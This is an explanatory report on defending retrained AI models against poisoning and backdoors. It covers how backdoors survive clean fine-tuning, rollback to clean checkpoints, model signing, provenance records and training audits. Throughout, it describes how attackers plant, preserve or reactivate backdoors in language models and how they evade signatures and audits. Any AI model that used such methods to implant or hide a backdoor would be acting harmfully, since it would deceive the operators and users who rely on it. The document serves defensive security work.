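In one experiment, researchers gave many backdoored variants of one model the same clean fine-tuning to find out what helped a backdoor survive. When the alignment between backdoor and clean gradients was close to zero, the weakest backdoors ended at 23% and the strongest at 95%. Among backdoors of similar strength, those better aligned with the clean data generally survived better. The attacker could improve the alignment without the developer's data by using other examples of the same kind of work.

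Planting the backdoor in the largest model cut the share of test problems it could solve from 34% to 7%, and the developer's training did not restore its performance. This makes the result less alarming, because a developer who compared the supplied model with published results for the original would have good reason to reject it. The two smaller models solved none of the problems before the attack, so the same comparison would give no warning for them.

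### Preventing forgetting can protect the backdoor

An operator who updates a model usually wants it to keep its old abilities. The methods that preserve those abilities can also preserve a backdoor, because the model has learned that too. Cui and colleagues measured this on the 1.5B model by repeating the second round of training in three ways.

| Method in the second round | Backdoor success | Film reviews | Mathematics | Programming |
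|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update all weights on the new subjects | 67% | 81% | 46% | 46% |
| The same, with clean film reviews mixed in | 100% | 88% | 41% | 46% |
| Freeze part of the model | 100% | 95% | 58% | 10% |

Replaying clean reviews from the task the backdoor targeted helped the backdoor survive. The reviews did not contain the trigger, so training on them did not teach the model a different response to it. Replay also kept the model close to its earlier way of handling reviews, which the backdoor depended on. The near-perfect survival in the earlier table also comes from training with replay. Without replay, even the backdoor designed to last lost a third of its strength.

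In Pawlak and colleagues' experiments, replaying stored clean images stopped poison in one task from damaging the others. Replay protects whatever the model has already learned, so it helps against later attacks but also protects a backdoor that is already there.

Methods that penalise changes to the old model raise the same problem. Guo and colleagues measured how far weights moved on the digits, and the average was 5.46 units under these methods and 9.21 under replay. Their backdoors survived about equally well under both, but the attacker had used more of the network against replay to allow for the larger movement.

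Training hard enough to remove a backdoor can also reduce a model's accuracy. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) measured this loss in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. One backdoored version scored 64% on CIFAR-100. Three methods of cleaning it with further training lowered the score to between 41% and 52%. The paper's own method, which tries to subtract only the backdoor's contribution to the weights, left the score at 64%.

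*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes another targeted approach. The defender plants a harmless backdoor with a known trigger, hoping to displace the unknown one, and then trains the model to forget the harmless one. Across 115 experiments, planting the harmless backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the forgetting step removed almost all the rest. When the model contained up to four backdoors planted together, the planting step erased only about 36%.

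### When a low success rate is misleading

A backdoor that no longer responds to its trigger may still leave traces in the weights. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) found that a slightly altered trigger could reactivate backdoors that standard defences had apparently removed, even when the attacker could only send inputs to the model and see the outputs. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) warns that a very low attack success rate does not prove that a defence has eliminated the backdoor.

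Incremental retraining also lets an attacker revive a planted behaviour by adding a little more poisoned data. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that as few as 50 poisoned samples restored a high attack success rate in models cleaned by older methods. The rate rose much more slowly in a model cleaned by the paper's own method, which suggests that the older methods had not fully removed the backdoor. Without that comparison, the 50-sample figure would be hard to interpret, because Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90 examples to plant a new backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo.

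In most of Li and colleagues' tests, backdoors also lasted longer when the attacker poisoned two or five updates instead of one. With the rising and falling learning rate, though, none of these backdoors survived the first clean update.

### What decides survival

The studies' findings conflict less than their headline results suggest. Clean training weakened most ordinary backdoors, and in most cases where a backdoor survived almost intact, the attacker had prepared for later training. Cui and colleagues' directly edited backdoors are an exception. In two of the three models they lasted without that preparation, although they had worked only about half the time to begin with. Survival depended on how firmly the attacker had established the backdoor, how far later training moved the weights it used, and whether training moved them in a direction that weakened it. The number of updates matters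 less than what they change, as the agent that kept training on the same examples shows.

The best evidence about attackers who can supply only data or feedback is still Li and colleagues' result that one-off backdoors fade. That result comes from small image classifiers, and nobody has shown that it holds for a large language model over dozens of retraining rounds. The supplier of a base model has a much better chance of planting a backdoor that lasts, because they can test it against realistic further training before releasing the model.

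### How far back a clean checkpoint must lie

An operator who finds a backdoor can't safely wait for later clean updates to remove it. The alternative is to roll back to an earlier checkpoint. The operator has to choose one that predates the first poisoned update, which may have happened long before the first sign of trouble.

If the operator knows the trigger, they can test every stored checkpoint to find the earliest one that responds. Testing only a few and narrowing the range is riskier, because the trigger's success rate can fall and rise again. The poisoning may also have begun before the earliest checkpoint that responds, since an attacker who adds a few examples per round may need several rounds to produce a visible effect. The checkpoints just before that one are therefore suspect too, as they are after Pang and colleagues' quiet phase.

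If the operator knows who supplied the poison, the records of that source give a better date. The safe checkpoint is the last one before any data from that source entered training. *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) proposes a rule for federated learning that can preserve more of the training. Once the server has identified the malicious devices, it estimates how much they influenced each stored model and returns to the most recent one where that influence is below a set limit. *FedRecover* (2022) instead starts again from the initial model and uses the stored training history to reduce the work of retraining. Both methods depend on identifying the attackers correctly.

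An operator who knows neither the trigger nor the source of a planted behaviour has to go back to the last checkpoint trained before outsiders could influence the data. For a model that has always learned from its users, that is the version from before the first round of training on user data.

Keeping every checkpoint is expensive when retraining is frequent. On a five-hour cycle like Cursor's, a month contains 144 rounds, so an operator who keeps only the last 50 checkpoints can go back about ten days. The operator can instead keep versions that are roughly 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 rounds old, which covers seven months with 11 checkpoints. Because of the gaps between them, the operator may have to go back about twice as far as necessary and repeat more of the training.

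The operator also needs the data from each round, because retraining on the same poisoned examples would bring the backdoor back. If the operator starts from the same base model every round and reuses all the old data, going back to an earlier checkpoint doesn't help until the poisoned examples are removed. If the backdoor came with the base model, as in the experiments by Cui et al. and Zhan et al., every checkpoint was trained from that model, and the only clean starting point is a different base model.

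## What a signature on a model proves

An operator who goes back to an old checkpoint needs to know that nobody has altered the stored copy. A cryptographic signature can show that, but not whether the training data were clean.

In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a standard format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, explains that the format covers a whole model as one unit, whatever its size or file type.

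### From files to a signature

A model is usually a folder of files. The weights may take up several files, and others hold settings and the tokenizer, which converts text into tokens. The signing software first calculates a hash of each file, a short value that depends on every bit of the contents. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash is always 256 bits long, and finding a different file with the same hash would take around 2^256 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

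The software lists the file names and hashes in a manifest, then signs the manifest with a secret number called a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can produce a valid one without the private key. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model doesn't change.

As the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes, the recipient then decides whether to accept models from this signer, checks the signature on the manifest, and recalculates the hashes of the files on disk to compare them with those in the manifest.

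A toy model has three files, each containing a single letter. After the owner signs the model, someone changes the weights file from "c" to "d". The table shows the first eight characters of each SHA-256 hash.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash the recipient calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings ("a") | ca978112 | ca978112 | Match |
| Tokenizer ("b") | 3e23e816 | 3e23e816 | Match |
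| Weights ("c", now "d") | 2e7d2c03 | 18ac3e73 | Mismatch |

One mismatched hash is enough to reject the model. The attacker could put the new hash in the manifest, but the owner's signature would then fail. The attacker could also sign the new manifest with their own key. The hashes and the signature would then all be valid, and the recipient would catch the substitution only by checking whose key signed the manifest.

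Deleting a file also breaks the match. In Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), a demonstration removes the settings file from a signed language model, and verification fails. However, the signer can leave files out of the manifest, and the signature doesn't protect those files. The example in Sigstore's *model_signing*, the documentation for the OMS software, leaves out a README file.

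### Keys, accounts and a public log

In key-based signing, the owner keeps one private key for a long time and publishes the public key, often inside a certificate that links it to the owner's name. Anyone who steals the private key can sign whatever they like.

Sigstore, an open-source project, replaces the long-lived key with a login through a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. After the signer logs in, their software creates a temporary key pair, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate linking the public key to the signer's account. The software signs the manifest, records the signature in a public log and discards the private key. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, the recipient can use the log's timestamp to confirm that the signer used the key before the certificate expired.

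According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, a valid signature shows that someone logged in to a particular account at a particular time and signed these files. It doesn't show that they were entitled to use the account, or that the model is good.

The public log is a transparency log. Its operator can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without leaving evidence. Software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one value remains. Anyone who has kept an earlier value can detect whether old entries have been changed or removed. Proving that an entry is in a log of a billion entries takes only about 30 hashes.

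The log gives independent evidence of when a signature existed, and lets owners search for signatures under their name that they didn't make. It does not rule out split-view attacks, in which different users receive different models, although Google claims it does. Someone who controls an account could sign two models, log both and send them to different users, and every user's check would pass. Both entries would be in the log, but somebody would have to look there to discover the attack. Sigstore itself warns that misbehaviour by its services could go unnoticed if no outside party monitors the logs.

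### Seven cases

The table assumes that the recipient checks the signature and refuses to load a model that fails.

| Case | Effect of the signature | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps a file in storage after signing | Stops it | The hash no longer matches |
| Someone alters the model during download | Stops it | The hash no longer matches |
| An impostor publishes a model under a well-known name | Stops it if the recipient requires the real publisher's identity | The impostor can sign only as themselves |
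| An attacker serves an old version that the owner signed | Does nothing by itself | The old signature is still valid |
| A thief signs with the owner's account or key | Doesn't stop it, but a monitored log helps trace it | The signature is genuine |
| Someone loads an unsigned adapter on a signed base model | Does nothing | The manifest doesn't cover the adapter |
| The owner trains on poisoned data and signs the result | Doesn't stop it, but helps trace the affected copies later | The owner signed exactly what training produced |

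### Swapped files and false publishers

A swapped file can do harm during training as well as deployment, because many operators start each retraining round from the last checkpoint. Suppose someone alters the stored copy of checkpoint 40. An operator who checks signatures only before deployment could train checkpoint 41 from the altered copy and sign the result. Google therefore recommends checking a model's signature before using the model in another training run.

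A swap before signing is harder to catch. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication, and recommends signing as early as possible. A second signature at publication can then cover the release process. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company signs each version after training, optimization and packaging, just before publishing it. That signature alone would not reveal a change made during packaging.

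Anyone who downloads a model also needs a trustworthy copy of the publisher's public key or certificate. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* tells users to download the model, the signature and the certificate from NVIDIA's services. An attacker who controlled all of those services could replace all three. A user who already had the certificate from an earlier download would notice the substitution.

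An impostor can produce a valid signature under their own name, so a "signed" label alone doesn't identify the publisher. Google (2023) argues that signatures would make attacks like PoisonGPT, a tampered language model, detectable, because the model would either fail the check or be traceable to whoever signed it. But if the impostor used a throwaway account, the signature might be traceable only to that account.

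For ordinary software, PyPI's *Security model and considerations* suggests watching for a change of publisher. PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, shows users which identity published a package, so someone who trusted the first publisher can notice a later release from a different one. This gives no protection if the first publisher was already an impostor.

Model hubs, the websites where developers share models, could make these checks easier. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle, a hub owned by Google, automatically signed models during upload under the uploader's identity. Access controls determined who could sign for an organisation, which would help users tell Meta's models from those uploaded by a similarly named account. But users have to trust the hub to link each upload to the right identity. They also can't tell from a signature made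 at upload whether the files were changed beforehand.

### An old version served again

An attacker may want to bring back an old checkpoint because it has a weakness that the operator has since fixed. For example, if the operator removed a backdoor last week, the version signed last month still contains it and still passes the signature check.

The Update Framework's *Security* calls this a rollback attack, which is different from the operator's own rollback to an earlier checkpoint. The Update Framework (TUF) is a design for distributing software updates safely. It also describes a freeze attack, in which the attacker keeps supplying the version a computer already has, so that the computer does not detect a newer one.

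To prevent the first attack, a computer must reject anything older than what it has already received. To detect the second, it must be able to detect when it may be missing updates. For models, the operator could support both checks by, for example, signing a short statement such as "version 813 is current until 18:00". Each server would store the highest version number it had accepted, and raise an alarm if the statement expired without a replacement. A newly installed server would have no stored version number, but the expiry time would still limit how old a statement it could accept.

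A simple age limit on signatures is weaker. If an operator releases a checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor did, and servers accept signatures up to 24 hours old, an attacker can choose among the last four or five versions.

Sigstore uses TUF to distribute the keys that recipients need to check its certificates and log. This can protect recipients from outdated keys, but doesn't show which version of a model is current. Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions* explains that TUF is designed for cases where attackers control every online server and key, but typically requires developers to manage their own keys.

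### A stolen signing identity

A thief who gets into the owner's account can sign anything the account is allowed to sign, and recipients can't tell those signatures from the owner's. Sigstore doesn't prevent this, but it recommends two-factor authentication to make account theft less likely.

Sigstore's public log still gives the owner a chance to discover the theft, because recipients who use its standard checks will reject the thief's signatures unless they appear in the log. By contrast, someone who copies an ordinary private key can sign models on their own computer without leaving a public record, and the owner may find out only when a bad model turns up.

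Discovery takes time, and recipients may load the false model in the meantime. TUF requires several keys for important decisions, so that stealing one is not enough. In Sigstore's threat model, for example, any change to Sigstore's own root keys needs signatures from three of five keyholders. Collecting several signatures would be slow for a model released every five hours, but an operator could require them for rarer decisions, such as changing which accounts may sign releases.

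### A new adapter on a signed base

If an unmerged adapter is in a separate folder, the base model's signature check will pass, and the software may then load the adapter without checking it.

The Coalition for Secure AI says that producers must sign every new model artifact, including those from retraining or fine-tuning. When an adapter is merged into the base model, that means signing the full set of merged weights. When the adapter stays separate, signing only the adapter file is not enough, because someone could load it on a different base model or an old version of the right one. TUF calls this a mix-and-match attack, and Red Hat raises the same objection to signing files individually. The operator can prevent the attack with one signed manifest that covers both the base model and the adapter.

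This is also convenient for frequent updates, because the operator can reuse the hashes of an unchanged base model in the new manifest and calculate only the adapter's hash. A recipient still needs to check the base files, because someone could have altered them since the last release.

### A poisoned model with an honest signature

Suppose 200 dishonest votes like those in Hillel and colleagues' experiment enter a chatbot's training data, and the operator does not notice. The training software runs as intended and produces a checkpoint that recommends insecure code. The operator signs the checkpoint, and it passes verification on every server. The hashes match because the files are exactly those that training produced.

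The signature even protects the planted behaviour from unauthorised changes. If someone removed that behaviour from a copy of the model, the copy would fail the signature check, while the original would still pass.

Google's 2023 post lists a compromised training process among the problems that model signing does not cover. In its later post on the first stable version of the signing software, Google says that signing and verification guarantee that each user can trust the model, assuming "the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised".

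Even that condition is not enough for a model that learns from outsiders. In the chatbot example, no attacker has entered the operator's computers or changed the training code, so the infrastructure could be entirely trustworthy while the model learns from dishonest votes. Users can trust the model's behaviour only if the operator also has grounds to trust the data and the tests.

Signing a dataset makes later changes to it detectable. In that limited sense, Red Hat is right to list data poisoning among the attacks that signing helps to prevent. But checking the signature won't reveal false examples that were in the dataset when it was signed, and user feedback already contains them when the operator collects it.

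Signing has some value after the operator discovers the poisoning. The manifest identifies the exact files, so the operator can find every copy of the affected version and establish which servers loaded it, provided they kept records. Tracing the poisoning to particular users or examples also requires signed statements about the data and the training run.

The Coalition for Secure AI acknowledges that a signature doesn't itself guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. Its paper also says, less convincingly, that signing makes producers immune to claims of negligence or liability. If a signed model were faulty, the signature would be evidence that the producer had released it.

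### Signing several versions a day

A developer who releases one model a year can log in and sign it by hand, but an operator with 33 releases a week will almost certainly automate signing.

Sigstore lets an automated process sign a model under its own identity. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) describes the format of these identities on several services. On GitHub Actions, which runs automated tasks for software projects, the identity includes the project, the code branch and the file that defines the task. A recipient can therefore require a signature from the official release process instead of accepting one from any employee. But the signature shows only that the process ran, not that anyone with authority to approve the model had looked at it.

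Anyone who can edit or start the signing process may be able to obtain a valid signature. PyPI gives this warning about software packages and advises projects to limit who can trigger their publishing process. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* argues that monitoring the log helps keep a rogue insider from releasing models in the company's name. Monitoring works best when the insider signs a model outside the normal schedule. It helps less if the insider changes the reward or the data and waits for the next release, because that signature looks like all the others.

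Monitoring also becomes harder as the number of genuine signatures grows. A person checking the log could easily miss one extra signature in a week with 33 genuine ones. Software should instead match each log entry to a training run in the operator's own records and raise an alarm if there is no match.

Signing a model through Sigstore's public log can reveal a company's release schedule. Each log entry contains the model's hash and the signer's certificate, so a competitor could count the releases even though the weights stay secret. A company that wants to keep its schedule private can use the signing software with a private Sigstore service, but then outsiders can't monitor the log.

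### Withdrawing a signed checkpoint

Sigstore's certificates expire quickly, so they don't need to be revoked, but their expiry doesn't revoke the models they were used to sign. The signature on a withdrawn checkpoint stays valid because the log still proves that the signer signed the checkpoint before the certificate expired.

Suppose an operator discovers at version 812 that poisoned data entered training at version 640. The 173 versions from 640 to 812, released over about 36 days, are then suspect, and all have valid signatures. The operator can put their hashes on a blocklist, an approach Sigstore suggests for small organisations. If servers also track version numbers, a single signed rule to accept nothing below version 813 would block them all.

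The operator may then want to restore checkpoint 639, the last clean one. A server that refuses older versions to prevent replay attacks will reject it under its old number, so the operator needs to release the same weights again as version 813, with a new signed statement that they are current.

Withdrawing a stolen key by rejecting every signature made with it would also reject legitimate releases. TUF lets the key's owner record when the theft occurred, so that earlier signatures remain valid. This requires a reliable record of when each signature was made, such as a timestamp in a transparency log, because a thief could otherwise backdate a signature.

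### Checking at load time

Checking the signature only at download leaves time for someone to alter the stored files before use. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking it again immediately before the software loads the model into memory.

The time the check takes depends on the model's size. NVIDIA's catalog lists a version of Llama 3.1 at 131 GB. Software that reads and hashes 2 GB per second would check it in about 66 seconds. That is a small part of a five-hour cycle but a noticeable delay for a server that has to start quickly. The OMS software can divide large files into pieces and hash them separately.

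Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* presents a tool that enforces the check in Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many machines. The tool verifies a model before the application starts and blocks the application if the check fails. It acts only on applications that carry a particular label when Kubernetes creates them. A service that loads a new checkpoint every few hours without restarting would therefore need its own check each time. Sigstore describes the tool as an alpha-stage proof of concept.

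### Who signs models

NVIDIA, the clearest example of adoption, has signed the models it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025. According to its 2026 documentation, all of them are signed. The catalog includes models that other companies developed, such as Meta's Llama. For those models, the signature shows that NVIDIA published the copy, but it doesn't by itself show that the copy matches the developer's release.

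NVIDIA's software for running the models automatically compares downloaded files with expected checksums, which are short values similar to hashes. Users have to check the signature themselves by identifying the right version, downloading the model, signature and certificate, and running another program, so many probably skip it.

IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore and tells users which IBM account the signature should come from, but it labels the feature experimental and warns that it may change. The automatic signing on Kaggle that OpenSSF described in July 2025 was a prototype.

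*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the signing software in April 2025. It said that nothing on Kaggle or Hugging Face, two large model hubs, showed whether an uploaded model matched what its developers had trained. The software was still maturing after that announcement, and version 1.1.1, released that October, was labeled "alpha".

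These efforts mainly help people who download models. Users of hosted chatbots and coding assistants never receive the weights, so they have no files to check. When these services are frequently retrained, the operator has to verify its own models between training and deployment.

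## Records of the data and the training run

To trace a poisoned checkpoint to the users or suppliers behind it, an operator needs to know which data went into which training run. Provenance provides this information, which a signature on the model file does not, by recording where data or a model came from and what people and software did to it.

Software companies already keep such records for "builds", which turn source code into finished programs. In 2023, Google proposed treating a training run as a build too, with the data, training code and starting model as inputs and the new checkpoint as the output. Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) argue in *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* that models need these records even more than programs do. Engineers can take a program apart to see what it does, but they can test a model on only a small fraction of its possible inputs. After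 an attack on a training system, engineers can at least use the records to identify which models to examine and retrain.

### One record for one round

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists six kinds of information to record about a training run: the data, the code, the software environment, the settings, the hardware, and details such as start and end times. It is a position paper with no experimental results, but the list is a useful template. The table applies the list to an invented company that retrains a chatbot on user feedback, and adds test results and a link to the previous record. The hashes are shortened and made up.

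| Item | Entry in record 45 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Parent checkpoint | Checkpoint 44, hash 9b1c | Which weights did training start from? |
| Dataset manifest | Hash 5e07 of a list giving each example's hash and source | What did the model learn from? |
| Code version | Version 3fa2, including the filter and the reward | How did feedback become updates? |
| Software environment | Hash d610 of the installed software | Which libraries did the run use? |
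| Settings | Learning rate, batch size, data order, random seed | Could someone repeat the run? |
| Machine identity | The training service's account and the type of chip | What carried out the run? |
| Run details | Start and end times, hash of the training log | When did it happen? |
| Test results | Scores, with hashes of the test questions | How well did the checkpoint do, and on what? |
| New checkpoint | Checkpoint 45, hash c8d4 | Which weights came out? |
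| Previous record | Hash 71e9 of record 44 | Has anyone changed the earlier records? |

The training service signs the whole record. A five-hour cycle like Cursor's would produce 1,752 records a year, which take up little space because they hold hashes instead of data. But nobody can recover data from a hash, so the operator also has to keep the manifests and the examples. Tan and colleagues suggest recording some settings only as hashes to keep them confidential. The operator has to keep those settings too, because an investigator can't read a learning rate from its hash.

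Records should also cover filtering. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend treating each cleaned version of a dataset as a new dataset, with its own record and a link to the original. Without that link, an investigator would see the examples a filter kept but not the ones it removed. Cursor's fault with malformed tool calls began with a filter removing examples.

### Ten records and a suspect supplier

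Suppose the company also bought rated conversations from a supplier, V, for rounds 45 and 49, and later learns that V's staff faked the ratings. After round 46, the company had gone back to checkpoint 44 because of an unrelated fault.

| Record | Parent checkpoint | Data | Did V's data affect the checkpoint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 40 | Users | No |
| 42 | 41 | Users | No |
| 43 | 42 | Users | No |
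| 44 | 43 | Users | No |
| 45 | 44 | Users and V | Yes, directly |
| 46 | 45 | Users | Yes, through 45 |
| 47 | 44 | Users | No |
| 48 | 47 | Users | No |
| 49 | 48 | Users and V | Yes, directly |
| 50 | 49 | Users | Yes, through 49 |

An investigator searches the ten manifests for V and finds rounds 45 and 49. Following the parent links forward adds checkpoints 46 and 50. The investigator can then search the deployment logs for the hashes of those four checkpoints to see which servers ran them. The newest unaffected checkpoint is 48. Without the parent links, the investigator would have to suspect everything from round 45 onwards, and the company would go back to checkpoint 44, losing two good rounds of training.

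This works only if the manifests also cover indirect routes. V's data could reach checkpoint 48 through old examples that the company replays, or through a reward model trained on V's ratings. The company might also train on conversations between users and an affected checkpoint. If round 47 used conversations with checkpoint 46, then 47 and 48 would be suspect too, although neither their parents nor their manifests would show a link to V. The manifest should list the reward model, the checkpoint that users were talking to, and the original source of every replayed example.

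The links between records make later changes detectable. If someone deletes V from record 45, that record's hash changes and no longer matches the copy stored in record 46. To hide the deletion, they would have to rewrite and re-sign all six records from 45 to 50. An insider who controls the training service's account could do that. The company can guard against it by sending the hash of each new record to an outside party or a public log, because the last hash in the rewritten chain would then differ from the one the company sent.

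### Who writes the record

A record that is false from the start passes all these checks, so it matters what software writes it and who controls that software. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe three ways to collect the information:

- The training software can log whatever it reads and writes. It may miss data that arrive by another path, and many training libraries let engineers add data or code to a run already in progress.
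- The operator can extract the information from storage logs, which cover every file access. It is often hard to work out from such logs which datasets and models the files belonged to.
- The operator can run training in a sandbox that blocks access to anything outside a declared list. This gives the most complete record, but every team has to use it, and Chaudhuri and colleagues think full isolation would be difficult and costly.

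Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a framework that grades how well a build's record resists falsification. Google developed it from an internal system and later donated it to OpenSSF. SLSA's *Build* track defines four levels, and the last column of the table applies them to retraining.

| Level | Requirement | Protects against | For a retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing | There may be no record at all |
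| 1 | A record of how the build happened | Mistakes | An engineer could still write a false record |
| 2 | A signed record from a hosted build system | Tampering after the build | Later edits to the record break the signature |
| 3 | A hardened build system | Tampering during the build | The engineer who starts a run can't easily falsify its record |

The higher SLSA levels are difficult to reach for models. As Chaudhuri and colleagues explain, the software that generates the record has to run somewhere the person starting the build can't control. For models, that means building shared training systems that support specialised chips. In April 2024, Google was still adopting SLSA for its own models.

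A record is also more useful if the operator decides in advance what it should contain. SLSA is designed to let recipients compare a build's provenance with what they expected. An operator could expect the parent model to be the current release and the code to be the version that reviewers last approved. If an insider changed the reward and waited for the next scheduled release, the signature would look normal, but the code version in the record wouldn't match the approved one.

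None of these levels measures data quality. If a training run used V's fake ratings, a level 3 record would reliably show that it used them, but not that they were fake.

### Other ways to record the same facts

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends treating each signed record as a claim by a particular signer. The claim can be about a model's exact files, how it was made, or a property such as its test score. Recipients decide whose claims to accept, and can trust a signer less if one of their claims turns out to be false.

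Losing trust hurts a company that sells models, but that threat does little to deter an attacker who needs to succeed only once. Within a single company, the scheme's main benefit comes from separating the signers. If the training system signs the record of the run and an independent testing system signs the scores, an attacker has to compromise both to fake a good result for a bad checkpoint.

The coalition also describes three levels of maturity. At the lowest level, an organisation signs each model. At the next, it links the signatures of related models, which is enough to trace parent and child models in the example. Searching for supplier V requires the highest level, where the signed records contain structured details that software can check. A company's suppliers may be at a lower level than the company. An operator that starts from someone else's open model, as Cursor did with Kimi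 K2.5, can record the model's hash but can't fill in missing information about its training data.

A bill of materials lists what is in a product. CycloneDX, a standard format for software bills of materials, has a version for machine learning, and Tan and colleagues proposed using it to describe models at release. Chaudhuri and colleagues doubted that a separate format was necessary. They argued that SLSA provenance could hold the same supply-chain information and that model cards, the short public descriptions that accompany many models, usually contain the rest, but they said they might change their minds.

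A frequently retrained model needs a separate list for each released checkpoint. A single list for "the chatbot" would include V but not show that checkpoint 48 is unaffected.

C2PA, a standard first designed to show the origin and editing history of photographs and videos, comes closest to the example chain. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* recommends that each incremental checkpoint record the previous checkpoint and the training data as its "ingredients". A LoRA adapter similarly lists its base model and fine-tuning data. The guidance also covers how the operator splits data between training and testing, and the order in which the model processes it, since an attacker could tamper with either.

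A C2PA manifest can describe an adapter as a fine-tuned model that depends on its base, or describe the adapter and base as two models working together. C2PA had no guidance on how to record such combinations, so two companies could describe the same system differently. A search written for one format might then miss an affected adapter recorded in the other.

OpenSSF (2025) plans to extend the OMS signature format to include more of this information, such as training data sources and hardware. The file hashes and the training history would then be in one place.

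### How finely to record user data

A record could contain only the name of a dataset, or it could include a hash of every example. Chaudhuri and colleagues do not say which to use. They note that the detailed version is larger and takes more effort but can show whether a particular example was in the training data.

The hashes take little storage. At 32 bytes each, they would take up 32 MB for the million examples in Meta's heart dataset and 12.8 GB for a day of Cursor Tab's 400 million requests. The operator can combine them into a single hash for the record, as a transparency log does, and would later need only about 29 hashes to show that one request was among the 400 million.

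Storing the examples is harder. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that signing suits datasets with fixed versions better than logs that grow continuously as people use a product. An operator could freeze a copy of the log at the start of each round and sign that. The operator may also have to delete old data, such as when a user closes an account. The operator can keep the hash, but nobody can then inspect the deleted example for a hidden pattern or use it to repeat the training. Hashes of short messages can also reveal private information, because an outsider could guess a message and check whether its hash matches. Adding a secret random value to each message before hashing it prevents this.

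The choice of source label matters more than the choice of hash. If every example in the manifest has the source "users", an investigator can't separate 200 dishonest votes from the rest. The manifest needs at least an account identifier for each vote. An attacker with many accounts could still spread the votes across them, so it helps to also record when each account was opened and anything else that might link the accounts.

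### What governments recommend

*AI Data Security* (2025) is joint guidance from the US National Security Agency, two other US agencies, and cyber security agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends a signed, append-only ledger of changes to data, so that no single party can manipulate the data undetected. Such a ledger doesn't achieve this if one team holds both the only copy and the only signing key.

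The guidance explicitly covers data used for training on human feedback. The operator should sign the original data, and anyone who revises the data should sign the revision. Before each training run, the operator should verify the database's certificate. If the check fails, the operator should stop the run and audit the database. The NSA and its partners also want operators to test a model whenever new user feedback enters it. At 33 releases a week, an operator would have to automate most of these steps.

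The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published guidance on AI supply chains in October 2025 and updated it in March 2026. The guidance, co-signed by agencies from seven other countries, tells organisations to require a bill of materials for AI systems and to keep a registry of the model versions they have verified, tested and approved. It also warns that checking a hash only shows whether data matches the published source, so the check can't reveal changes made before publication.

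According to the Australian guidance, better tracking of a dataset's history should help organisations identify poisoned data early. That is reasonable when someone alters data after it is created, but tracking doesn't help with a vote that was dishonest when it was cast, because nobody needs to alter it afterwards.

According to the NSA guidance, gradual changes are more likely to be natural drift, and abrupt, dramatic changes are more likely to be an attack. This may be true on average, because natural drift is common, but it is a poor rule for deciding what to investigate. An operator following it would probably have mistaken the slow build-up of junk traffic in Nelson's experiments for drift. The guidance also recommends retraining on recent data to correct drift, which is what a slow attacker needs the operator to do.

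The source of the data is a better test of whether apparent drift is real than the speed of the drift. A real change in how people use the product should appear across many unrelated accounts. If the drift disappears when the operator removes the data from a few accounts, those accounts are worth investigating.

The guidance also suggests adding enough clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. This looks unreliable against backdoors, because diluting the poisoned data had little effect in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

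### Proving how a model was trained

An outside auditor who does not want to rely on the training system's own records can check them most directly by repeating the run from the parent checkpoint, with the same data, code and settings, and comparing the results. The Australian Cyber Security Centre similarly recommends that developers publish a model's components and instructions so that users can build it and compare checksums.

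Repeating a training run exactly is difficult. Many chips work at once, and the order in which they add numbers can vary. That order affects the result because computers store numbers with limited precision. A computer that keeps about seven digits calculates (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 as 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 as 1. Such differences are usually tiny but can grow over thousands of updates, and a difference in a single bit changes the checkpoint's hash. Chaudhuri and colleagues say that exactly reproducible builds are much harder to achieve for models than for ordinary software.

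Repeating every round also roughly doubles the computation needed for training. An auditor could instead repeat a random tenth of the rounds, which would add only about 10%. That would catch a single false record only one time in ten, but someone who falsified ten records would have a 65% chance of getting caught.

Proof-of-learning applies the same idea within a single run. The trainer saves intermediate checkpoints and the order of the data. The auditor picks some of the intervals between checkpoints, repeats the training for each, and accepts the result if it is close enough to the saved checkpoint. Saving 100 checkpoints of a model with 7 billion weights takes about 1.4 TB at two bytes per weight.

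The auditor has to accept small mismatches between the retrained and recorded weights because of rounding differences, and a cheat can exploit this tolerance. Suppose the cheat already has a finished model and invents a training record that reaches it in very short steps, with a learning rate so low that real training would also barely move the weights. The retrained and recorded weights will then be close together at the end of each stretch, and the auditor may accept every one. Researchers have published attacks of this kind. Auditors can limit the permitted settings, but they would then need to know how much rounding error is normal for each type of model and chip.

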